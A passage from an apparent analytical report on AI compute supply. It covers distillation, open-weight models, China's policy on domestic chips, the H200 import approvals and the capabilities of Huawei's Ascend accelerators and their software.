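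The argument fits markets further down the supply chain less well. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, which is spread over a dozen providers. The figures for HBM and packaging are far higher. The paper also cites Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that economies of scale in compute, data and talent push the market towards concentration. Many of today's providers may have trained their models when a frontier run was much cheaper, so the index does not show how many could pay for the next one.

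### Efficiency gains

Better algorithms and chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations. As a result, the number of developers that can pass any fixed threshold rises quickly. The first model above 10²⁶ operations was SpaceXAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the threshold used in the European Union's AI law, by the end of 2028.

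But the frontier keeps moving, because the leading developers use the same efficiency improvements, often before others learn of them, and use the savings to train larger models and serve more users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which use of a cheaper resource grows so much that total spending on it rises. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only three- to fourfold. Efficiency gains therefore let more developers train models that match last year's frontier, but they don't make accelerators any easier to get.

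### Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation means training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts and collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them, then trains the student to predict those answers token by token. The teacher's developer has already paid for the trial and error behind good answers, and the student learns from the results.

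A rough calculation shows how much compute this can save and how much it cannot. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running the model. Suppose a student uses 40 billion weights for each token and learns from 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers (all the figures in this example are invented). That takes:

6 × 40 billion × 10 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

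The distillation takes about one two-hundred-thousandth of the operations in Grok 4's training run. But the student model first has to learn language and general knowledge. Training it on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 1,500 times as many as the distillation. A developer can skip this step by starting from an open-weight model, whose weights another developer has published.

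Distillation can therefore replace only part of the compute a developer needs. It replaces much of the reinforcement learning and experimentation, but developers still need accelerators for general training and for serving users. It also requires access to a stronger model, whose owner can close accounts or hide the model's reasoning. A distilled model can occasionally beat its teacher on particular tasks, but a developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to learn from, so distillation mainly reduces how far followers lag behind.

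According to the Epoch Brief, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. The gap in scores is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Spending alone would suggest a much longer delay. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, while the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which publish open-weight models, spent $216 million and $141 million in roughly comparable twelve-month periods. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai, which corresponds to about two years of growth in frontier training at the current rate of fivefold a year. The comparison is crude, because budgets do not directly measure the size of training runs and other open-weight developers may have spent more. Still, the large gap between two years and four months suggests that followers save a great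 deal by copying published methods, distilling stronger models and avoiding the leaders' failed experiments, although the figures do not show how much each contributes.

Open-weight models also let companies use and modify models they could never train themselves. Being unable to train a model is therefore less of a disadvantage, but these companies still depend on a developer with a large cluster being willing to publish its next model.

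### Startups that rent

OpenAI and Anthropic show most clearly that a frontier developer does not have to own its accelerators. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, nearly all of them rented. The rental market therefore lets newcomers in, or at least it did when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first large contracts.

Newcomers face a harder market than these two companies did. Both had cloud partners that were also investors, and they began when training a frontier model took far fewer accelerators. A startup now has to find a cluster that the two companies have not already reserved. According to Epoch AI, they are the most likely cause of this year's tight supply and higher rental prices.

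Large clusters still come onto the market, as when SpaceX rented out Colossus 1. But the tenant was Anthropic, which could pay more for the cluster in a year than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. A startup can still rent enough compute for a specialised model or for distillation. To train a frontier model, it would first have to convince investors to commit billions of dollars.

### Universities and governments

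A university group with a generous allocation of 1,000 H100s would need 40 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. It could repeat GPT-4's run, which OpenAI finished in 2022, in about 19 months. Cost therefore shuts academic groups out of frontier training in any market, and a shortage makes their position worse. They can study and adapt open-weight models and test new training methods on small models, but they cannot check whether a method still works at the largest scale.

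Governments outside the United States and China have more money but can get few accelerators. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the world's total. The five large American companies hold 71 per cent, which leaves about a fifth for everyone else, including SpaceX and the smaller American cloud companies.

A wealthy government could pay for one frontier training run. At the release price of $34,000 each, 145,000 H100s cost $4.9 billion, excluding buildings and power. Keeping up with later frontier runs would be much harder. If runs grow fivefold a year without lasting longer, and chips improve at their usual rate, the cost of the chips would rise almost fourfold a year, to about $19 billion after one year and $70 billion after two.

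Attracting data centres does not solve this problem by itself, because their owners rent to whoever pays most. The British cloud company Nscale, for example, has a large contract with Anthropic. A government could make a subsidy or a grid connection conditional on reserving part of a new data centre for domestic researchers and companies. The reserved part would probably be too small to train a frontier model, but it could be enough to adapt open-weight models and run them under the government's control.

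## China's policy of buying domestic chips

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet for about a year its government has held back imports of the Nvidia accelerators that could add to it fastest. Press reports often describe a "shift to domestic chips" in China. The phrase covers four different things:

- **Refused imports.** Chinese officials withhold permission for chips that the United States allows Nvidia to sell.
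- **Procurement rules.** The government decides which chips public bodies and state-funded data centres may buy.
- **Informal pressure.** Officials tell private companies which chips to prefer, without publishing a rule.
- **Hedging.** Companies buy or design domestic chips on their own initiative, in case Washington cuts off American ones.

If the United States dropped all its export controls, Chinese buyers would lose most of their reason to hedge against them, but import refusals, procurement rules and informal pressure would continue until the Chinese government changed its policy.

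### Published rules

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a notice on government procurement in September 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the notice, public buyers deduct 20 per cent from the price of a domestic product before comparing it with a foreign one. A domestic server priced at 1.2 million yuan is counted as 960,000 yuan, so it beats a foreign one priced at 1 million. A domestic product can therefore cost up to 25 per cent more than a foreign one and still win (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

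So far, this preference does little to favor Chinese accelerators. A product counts as domestic if a factory in China makes it or assembles it from parts into a new product with its own name and use. The finance ministry has five years to set minimum shares for Chinese components, each with a transition period of three to five years. Until then, a server that a Chinese factory assembles around Nvidia accelerators appears to qualify. The notice also bars public buyers from specifying a brand or treating suppliers differently because of their investors' nationality.

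The government has also begun to certify AI chips. On 26 May 2026 two state evaluation centres, one for information security and one for state secrets, published their first list of "secure and reliable" AI chips. It includes nine chips from seven makers, among them Huawei and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head (Li, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, 2026). In practice, the list is a purchasing catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. These buyers take part in Xinchuang, a long-running campaign to replace Western hardware and software in sensitive systems.

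Cambricon, one of the best-known Chinese designers, is missing from the May list, although it was on a separate Xinchuang list in December 2025. Companies choose whether to submit their chips, so its absence does not prove it failed a test. The list does not stop a private company such as ByteDance from buying other chips for its own data centres, but DIGITIMES reports that market observers expect certification to help vendors in business projects as well as public ones.

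### Unpublished orders and plans

The evidence for stricter measures comes from unnamed sources. In November 2025 two of them told Reuters that new data-centre projects with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that regulators had ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on the rest case by case. The sources did not identify the regulators, and it was unclear whether the order covered the whole country.

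A nationwide order would affect most of the industry, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. Reuters counted over $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021. At least one private developer, in the north-west, put a project with Nvidia chips on hold.

Other developers continued to plan for Nvidia chips. A year later, Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) designed around Nvidia's restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), which carries the review, reports that the developers include universities and ventures with local-government backing. The total includes buildings and power systems, and some projects may never go ahead. Even so, developers with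 public backing would be unlikely to publicize such plans if officials strictly enforced a nationwide ban, so the order probably covers only some provinces or allows many exceptions.

In June 2026, unnamed sources described a larger draft plan to Bloomberg. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, wants to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. The money would connect the country's scattered computing sites into one network by 2028. The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology, including AI chips.

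An 80 per cent minimum is looser than the order Reuters described, since it leaves up to a fifth for foreign suppliers. But it could do more for domestic chip makers because it comes with money to buy their products. The plan amounts to $59 billion a year, compared with an average of a little over $20 billion a year in the state funding Reuters counted.

Officials have also put informal pressure on private companies since 2025, when they discouraged large technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security. In July 2026, The Information reported that officials had offered Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. This division is practical because Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models in China that month, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia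 still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Because the guidance is unpublished, officials can also make exceptions for particular companies and change course without announcing it.

### Who kept the H200 out

The H200 shows how much each government restricts the market, because the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell the chip to China for most of 2026. President Trump approved these sales in December 2025, and the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications individually in January. Nvidia ships the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, and then to China.

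Almost no H200s arrived for months. ChinaAET (2025) reported that Nvidia hoped to make its first deliveries before the Lunar New Year in February, but that China had not approved them at the end of December. In April the US commerce secretary confirmed that China had bought none, according to the same digest's issue of 27 April 2026.

Some of the early delay came from the United States. ChinaAET (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that BIS had lost 101 employees, 19 per cent of its staff, in about a year. Some applications took months, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, personally approved nearly every licence. By May, however, the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

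Deliveries remained small after that. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The NDRC has to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

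According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the American licences reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, but China wanted most of them to stay outside the mainland. Officials directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many. At up to 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need up to 420 megawatts, excluding cooling.

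Two unnamed sources told Reuters that about that many were in storage there by early November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and that small quantities had come in through intermediaries.

The rule for finding a bottleneck also works here:

H200 imports = min(US licences, Chinese approvals, orders)

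| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences: ten companies, up to 100,000 each | up to 1 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November | about 600,000 |
| Total Chinese approvals, as reported in July | possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large companies | about 10,000 |

From May until at least October, Chinese approvals were therefore the limiting factor. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong would have added about 30 per cent to China's end-2025 stock of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents.

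By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $885,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, so a lack of orders cannot explain the stockpile. Chinese import policy is probably not the only reason for the price increase, since buyers without an American licence also have to use the unofficial market.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors. An H100 cost about $25,000 in 2024, and an H200 server cost about $37,000 per chip in China a year ago. At those prices, $2.4 billion buys only 65,000 to 96,000 chips. Earlier shipments were trivial, so either Nvidia had not yet sold most of the chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, or there were fewer of them than the sources believed. The Financial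 Times had reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mostly made for Chinese customers, which supports the first explanation.

On the same 17 November call, Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

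Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to stop, because sending more chips to Hong Kong made little sense while China withheld import approval. It also had a political reason, since Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier and US lawmakers were pressing for tighter controls. The evidence shows that China was mainly responsible for keeping the H200 out until October, but not who ended the sales in November.

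### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. But IDC put Nvidia's share of accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026 at 34 per cent (678,000 chips) and Huawei's at 28 per cent (572,000 chips), according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

Nvidia's claim is about its ability to compete and sell data-centre chips directly, whereas IDC counts shipments in China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC does not say which products make up the 34 per cent or whether they include the restricted B200 and B300. Given Kessler's testimony in July, licensed H200s can account for very few of these shipments. The rest may be weaker cards that US rules allow, older stock held by dealers, or restricted chips that came through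 intermediaries, but nobody has published a breakdown.

TrendForce's figures in the table come from *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). TrendForce counts chips that internet companies design for themselves as part of the Chinese share.

| Period | What the share measures | Foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI chip market | Nvidia 95% | no figure | Nvidia |
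| 2025 | AI chips delivered | 59% | 41% | Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | AI servers | 34% | 66% | TrendForce |
| First half of 2026 | Accelerators shipped | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4%, Hygon 3%, others | IDC |
| 2026, forecast | AI servers | 21% | 79% | TrendForce |

The two estimates for 2025 are far apart, probably because they count different products. Combining them into one series would wrongly suggest, for example, that Nvidia's share held steady at 34 per cent. Both series show a rapid decline for foreign suppliers. TrendForce expects their share to fall by more than a third in a year, and IDC reports that Nvidia shipped 44 per cent fewer chips than in the first half of 2025.

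That decline is about 530,000 chips. Huawei, which had shipped more than 300,000 a year earlier, offset at most half of it, and other Chinese designers supplied much of the rest. IDC's figures imply a total of about 2 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, half of the 4 million that Tom's Hardware gives for all of 2025. If the two totals are comparable, domestic chips replaced the ones Nvidia no longer supplied, but the number of accelerators reaching Chinese buyers hardly grew. These totals don't account for differences in performance between chips.

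The concentration index for these shipments is at least 2,040, compared with about 4,200 for accelerators worldwide by computing capacity. Chinese buyers can therefore choose among more designers than the global figure suggests. But many of those designers compete for manufacturing capacity at one foundry, SMIC, so switching between them does little to increase supply.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips, even weak ones. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The orders amount to one and a half times the number of chips all suppliers shipped in China in the first half of the year.

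The order probably overstates what the companies need. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports warnings that only a tenth of the order could arrive, and buyers who expect a tenth have reason to ask for more than they want. Even a tenth would be 300,000 cards worth $3.5 billion.

### The budgets for 2027

On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported, citing four unnamed sources, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips (carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). The sources linked the change to a US rule from November that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Chinese developers had been renting such chips, mostly in South-East Asia, to train their most advanced models.

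| | Nvidia spending planned for 2027 | Amount that may move | Expected domestic suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | at least 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) | up to half, or most if it loses all access | Huawei as the largest, possibly more from Enflame |
| Alibaba | more than Tencent, for chips and related hardware overseas | part, amount undecided | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | no figure | part, amount undecided | its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

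The 30 billion yuan figure comes from a single source and covers Nvidia chips, while the budget that Tencent may halve also covers rented chips and related hardware. If the two amounts are about the same, up to 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) would go to domestic suppliers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule before they decide on an amount. They did not respond to Reuters' questions.

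Some of the money may not be spent on chips because Chinese makers, according to the sources, cannot produce enough accelerators to meet demand. Three of the sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to be lower in 2027 than in 2026. For example, if Tencent cut 15 billion yuan from its Nvidia budget but found only 10 billion yuan worth of suitable domestic chips (an invented figure), its total spending would fall by 5 billion yuan.

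Public statements by executives also suggest this. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the US rule, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which would reduce its capital spending. If Tencent and Alibaba could get enough domestic chips of similar quality, losing access to Nvidia's would have set them back much less. Doubts about the returns on AI could also slow investment, but they would not explain why the companies are changing suppliers.

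### Beijing's policy and Washington's controls as causes

劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, attributes Nvidia's decline in China to both governments. The United States limits which chips Nvidia may sell, and China requires companies to get approval before importing those still allowed. The restrictions apply to different parts of the market, so the importance of each depends on the chip and the buyer.

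The United States bans direct exports of Blackwell chips such as the B300 to China, so Chinese import policy makes no difference to those sales. For the H200, Chinese import policy was more restrictive than US export policy from May to October. Chinese policy also determines what government agencies buy, and they would probably favour domestic chips even if the United States allowed all chip exports to China.

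The American rule restricting remote access is a more immediate cause of the change in the 2027 budgets than China's policy. Chinese officials had been discouraging Nvidia purchases for more than a year, but Tencent still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and reconsidered only after the United States imposed the rule.

Chinese policy contributed indirectly by increasing the companies' reliance on overseas data centres. Officials wanted most of the licensed H200s to remain outside the mainland, and the companies could not legally import anything better. They could avoid both governments' restrictions by renting data-centre capacity abroad, until Washington closed that loophole.

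The sources may also overstate Washington's part. People who work with Chinese technology companies risk less by blaming the US government than by criticising their own, and complaints about the damage might encourage Washington to enforce the rule less strictly. But the timing and Lau's public statement support their account.

It is harder to tell whether China would restrict Nvidia without the American controls. Huang argued that the controls forced American companies to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. But China let in only a small fraction of the H200s that the United States had licensed for sale, which weakens his argument. The order to state-funded data centres also became public during a pause in trade hostilities between the two countries. A government only responding to American restrictions would have had reason to relax its own policy then.

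By late 2025, however, Chinese officials had seen the United States tighten its controls repeatedly since 2022, and could reasonably expect it to withdraw permission for the H200 as well. If Chinese companies had filled their data centres with H200s, domestic designers would have lost the orders they need to improve their chips, and a new ban would have done more damage. Nvidia's halt in November, whatever the reason, shows that this supply was unreliable. American controls therefore probably strengthened the case for China's policy, but Xinchuang shows that the Chinese government also wants domestic technology for its own sake.

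If the US government enforced the remote-access rule loosely, Tencent and Alibaba could still move much of next year's spending back to rented Nvidia chips. Their investment in their own designs is harder to reverse. Once Alibaba has paid to develop a T-Head chip and adapted its software to it, each additional chip costs far less than the first, so the company has a reason to keep using it even if Nvidia's chips become available again.

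## Whether Chinese accelerators can replace Nvidia's

Tencent and Alibaba can move spending to domestic chips only where those chips can do the work. One accelerator is a substitute for another if it performs a particular task well enough at a total cost the buyer will accept. A chip can therefore replace Nvidia's for inference and fail to replace them for training a frontier model. The cost to compare is:

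cost per unit of work = (hardware + electricity + software labour) ÷ work done

The software work needed to switch chips is mostly a fixed cost. If adapting a company's models to a new chip costs $10 million (an invented figure), that adds $10,000 per chip for a buyer of 1,000 chips but only $100 for a buyer of 100,000. Large internet companies can therefore switch at a lower cost per chip than startups.

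Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has no authoritative price, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. The 950DT is therefore competitive for generating text, which is usually limited by bandwidth, but expensive for training, which depends more on arithmetic. For a company that cannot buy B300s, the 950DT is worth buying if it brings in more money than it costs.

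### Specifications and delivered chips

The table compares three Nvidia chips with those of Huawei, the largest domestic supplier. Speeds are peak rates in trillions of operations a second. The 910C's speed is the speed of a 384-chip system divided by 384, and Rubin's is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that it is 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950.

| | H200 | B300 | Rubin | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
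|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1,000 | 2,500 | no figure | 780 | no figure | no figure |
| 8-bit speed | 2,000 | 5,000 | no figure | not supported | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4-bit speed | not supported | 13,500–15,000 | about 35,000 | not supported | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

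On these figures, the 950DT has half the H200's 8-bit speed and five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for the same Chinese-made HBM, so a better chip design alone would not overcome the limits of that memory.

The two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 use the same logic dies but are for different tasks. According to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Eric Xu's speech presenting the company's chip roadmap, the 950PR is for prefill, the step in which an accelerator processes the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the step in which the accelerator generates the answer. A 140-gigabyte model could generate at most 57 tokens a second for a single user on Nvidia's B300 and at most 29 on a 950DT. A single 950PR does not have enough memory to hold the model.

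Splitting the work this way also saves scarce memory. Huawei calls the memory in both versions HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

The chips Huawei sells do not always match its roadmap. The Atlas 350, a card built around Huawei's 950PR chip, performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second and has 112 gigabytes of memory with 1.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 22 per cent fewer operations a second and 12 per cent less memory than Huawei announced for the chip.

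According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), only a fraction of Huawei's logic dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic. Shan and Patel tested a 950PR with the full 128 gigabytes of memory, and their timings were consistent with a two-die design. The card drew 203 watts with no program running.

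### Large linked systems

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 accelerators, any two of which can exchange data at the full speed of 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. Traffic that leaves the rack slows to 100 gigabytes a second per chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, and any two can exchange data at their full speed of 400 gigabytes a second.

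A large system suits mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. Operators can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores and reads fewer weights. The chips then exchange many very small messages, and how quickly each chip can send and receive them matters more than the speed of a single link.

At full size, Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system, which has 72 accelerators in one rack. By that comparison, each Huawei chip is much weaker, and Huawei needs 17 of them to match one Rubin accelerator and 160 cabinets to match seven Nvidia racks.

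Huawei's 8,192-chip system has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in total. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through links that many others share, so the chips cannot all communicate with one another at full speed. Programmers therefore have to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the data rate between the two halves of the system, which outsiders would need to judge how well it works as a whole.

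Copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, according to Xu, so a system this size needs optical fibre, with a module at each end to convert electrical signals into light. Wallstreetcn reports that for the Ascend 960 system, due in 2027, Huawei replaced 48,000 standard modules with 5,500 larger ones of its own design and saved over 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 chips.

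So many parts also mean frequent failures. If each of 48,000 modules failed once in 100 years on average (an illustrative rate), the system would lose one about every 18 hours. With 5,500 equally reliable modules, it would lose one about every week. In a training run all the chips wait for one another, so a broken link can stop the run unless the network quickly finds another path. Huawei says only that its new modules double the time the system runs without failure, which suggests that other parts also fail often. It gives the system's availability as 99.8 per cent, or about 17.5 hours of downtime a year.

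### Output per watt

The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators from the generation before the B300. Huawei's system can do 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and Nvidia's about 180 quadrillion, but Huawei's uses 4.1 times as much power:

relative output per watt = (300 ÷ 180) ÷ 4.1 ≈ 0.41

Huawei's system therefore needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. It does better on memory.

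| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | CloudMatrix 384, per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 | 4.1 | – |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 | 2.1 | 0.51 |
| Memory capacity | 1 | 3.6 | 0.88 |

Huawei's chips would need 250 kilowatts to match an Nvidia rack that draws 100, but the extra electricity costs much less than the hardware. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the additional 150 kilowatts would cost about $105,000 a year, while 72 accelerators at $40,000 each cost $2.9 million. The difference matters more where the grid connection is the limit, because a site with a fixed power supply could do only about 40 per cent as much computing with Huawei's system as with Nvidia's. Both calculations use peak speeds, and how close a developer gets to them depends heavily on software.

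### CUDA, CANN and the work of moving a model

CUDA is the set of compilers, libraries and other tools through which programs use Nvidia's chips. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018. Most AI developers rarely write for either directly. They use PyTorch, a programming framework that calls a ready-made routine, or kernel, for each operation in a model. Moving a model from Nvidia to Ascend involves several kinds of work:

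1. Engineers connect PyTorch to CANN's kernels with a Huawei add-on. A model built from common operations may then run.
2. They rewrite any special kernels that the developer wrote for CUDA. Each Ascend core has separate units for matrix arithmetic, for simpler calculations and for moving data, so the programmer has to divide the work differently.
3. They replace Nvidia's communication library with Huawei's and decide again how to spread the model over the chips.
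4. They compare results and speed with the Nvidia version, then correct whatever is wrong or slow.

Some of this work recurs with every update. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, runs on Ascend through a plug-in that replaces large parts of its code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, found that the plug-in supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the supported features change between versions. For training, *MindVL* (2025) warns that simple porting takes a lot of effort and loses performance, and argues for a framework built specifically for Ascend.

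Software can make as much difference as a new generation of chips. In a test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

Huawei is trying to get outsiders to improve its software. It said in March 2026 that it had fully open-sourced CANN, and has promised developers 30,000 development boards and a supply of computing power every year. It also gave the Ascend 950 hardware support for the way CUDA programs divide work into threads, although this takes up space on the die. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six software tools, five of them its own, including libraries for matrix arithmetic and for communication between chips. According to 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), DeepSeek's components raise one calculation, sparse attention, to 98.5 per cent of the hardware's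 peak.

Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem mature, while Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. Which description fits probably depends on the user. DeepSeek has engineers who can write their own kernels, and a company that runs DeepSeek's models can now reuse their work. A company with an unusual model and few specialists still has to do most of the porting itself.

### Models served on Ascend

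The strongest evidence of commercial use came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 hardware. DeepSeek said the system was already handling substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours of operation, it reported an average of about 98,000 input tokens per request, a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer, and a speed of about 138 tokens a second for the rest of each answer.

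凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) identifies the chip as the 950DT. Its headline gives one card's output as 138 tokens a second, but that is the speed of a single stream, and a card can serve several at once.

Caching explains much of the short wait. DeepSeek had already processed 97.2 per cent of the input tokens in earlier requests and could reuse the stored results, so an average request contained about 2,760 new tokens. At DeepSeek's rate of 26,030 new tokens a second per card, processing these takes one card 0.11 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for the whole prompt without caching.

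Counting cached tokens also makes comparisons with Nvidia misleading. With them included, DeepSeek's rate for one Ascend card is 929,600 tokens a second, or 80 billion a day. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cites a test in which a rack of 72 Nvidia chips handled 79 billion a day, but one Ascend card does not do the work of a whole rack. Without cached tokens, the card reads about 2.2 billion a day. Each Nvidia chip in the test handled 1.1 billion, but with shorter prompts and a different mix of reading and writing, so the two figures are not a fair test of which chip is faster.

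DeepSeek puts its revenue per card at 117.9 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card running constantly would earn back the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs in about seven weeks. Servers, power, staff and idle hours would make the payback period considerably longer, but the margin is wide enough to suggest that serving this model on Ascend is profitable. DeepSeek chose which two hours of data to publish, so results on an ordinary day may be worse.

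Other companies can now rent the same generation of hardware. Huawei Cloud scheduled its Ascend 950 cluster service to open in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

### Models trained on Ascend

Huawei has documented its own training runs in the most detail. It has published reports on three language models trained on its Ascend chips: *Pangu Ultra* (2025), which uses all its weights for every token, and two mixture-of-experts models, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). The reports show that Ascend clusters can train large language models, at least when Huawei's own engineers run the training.

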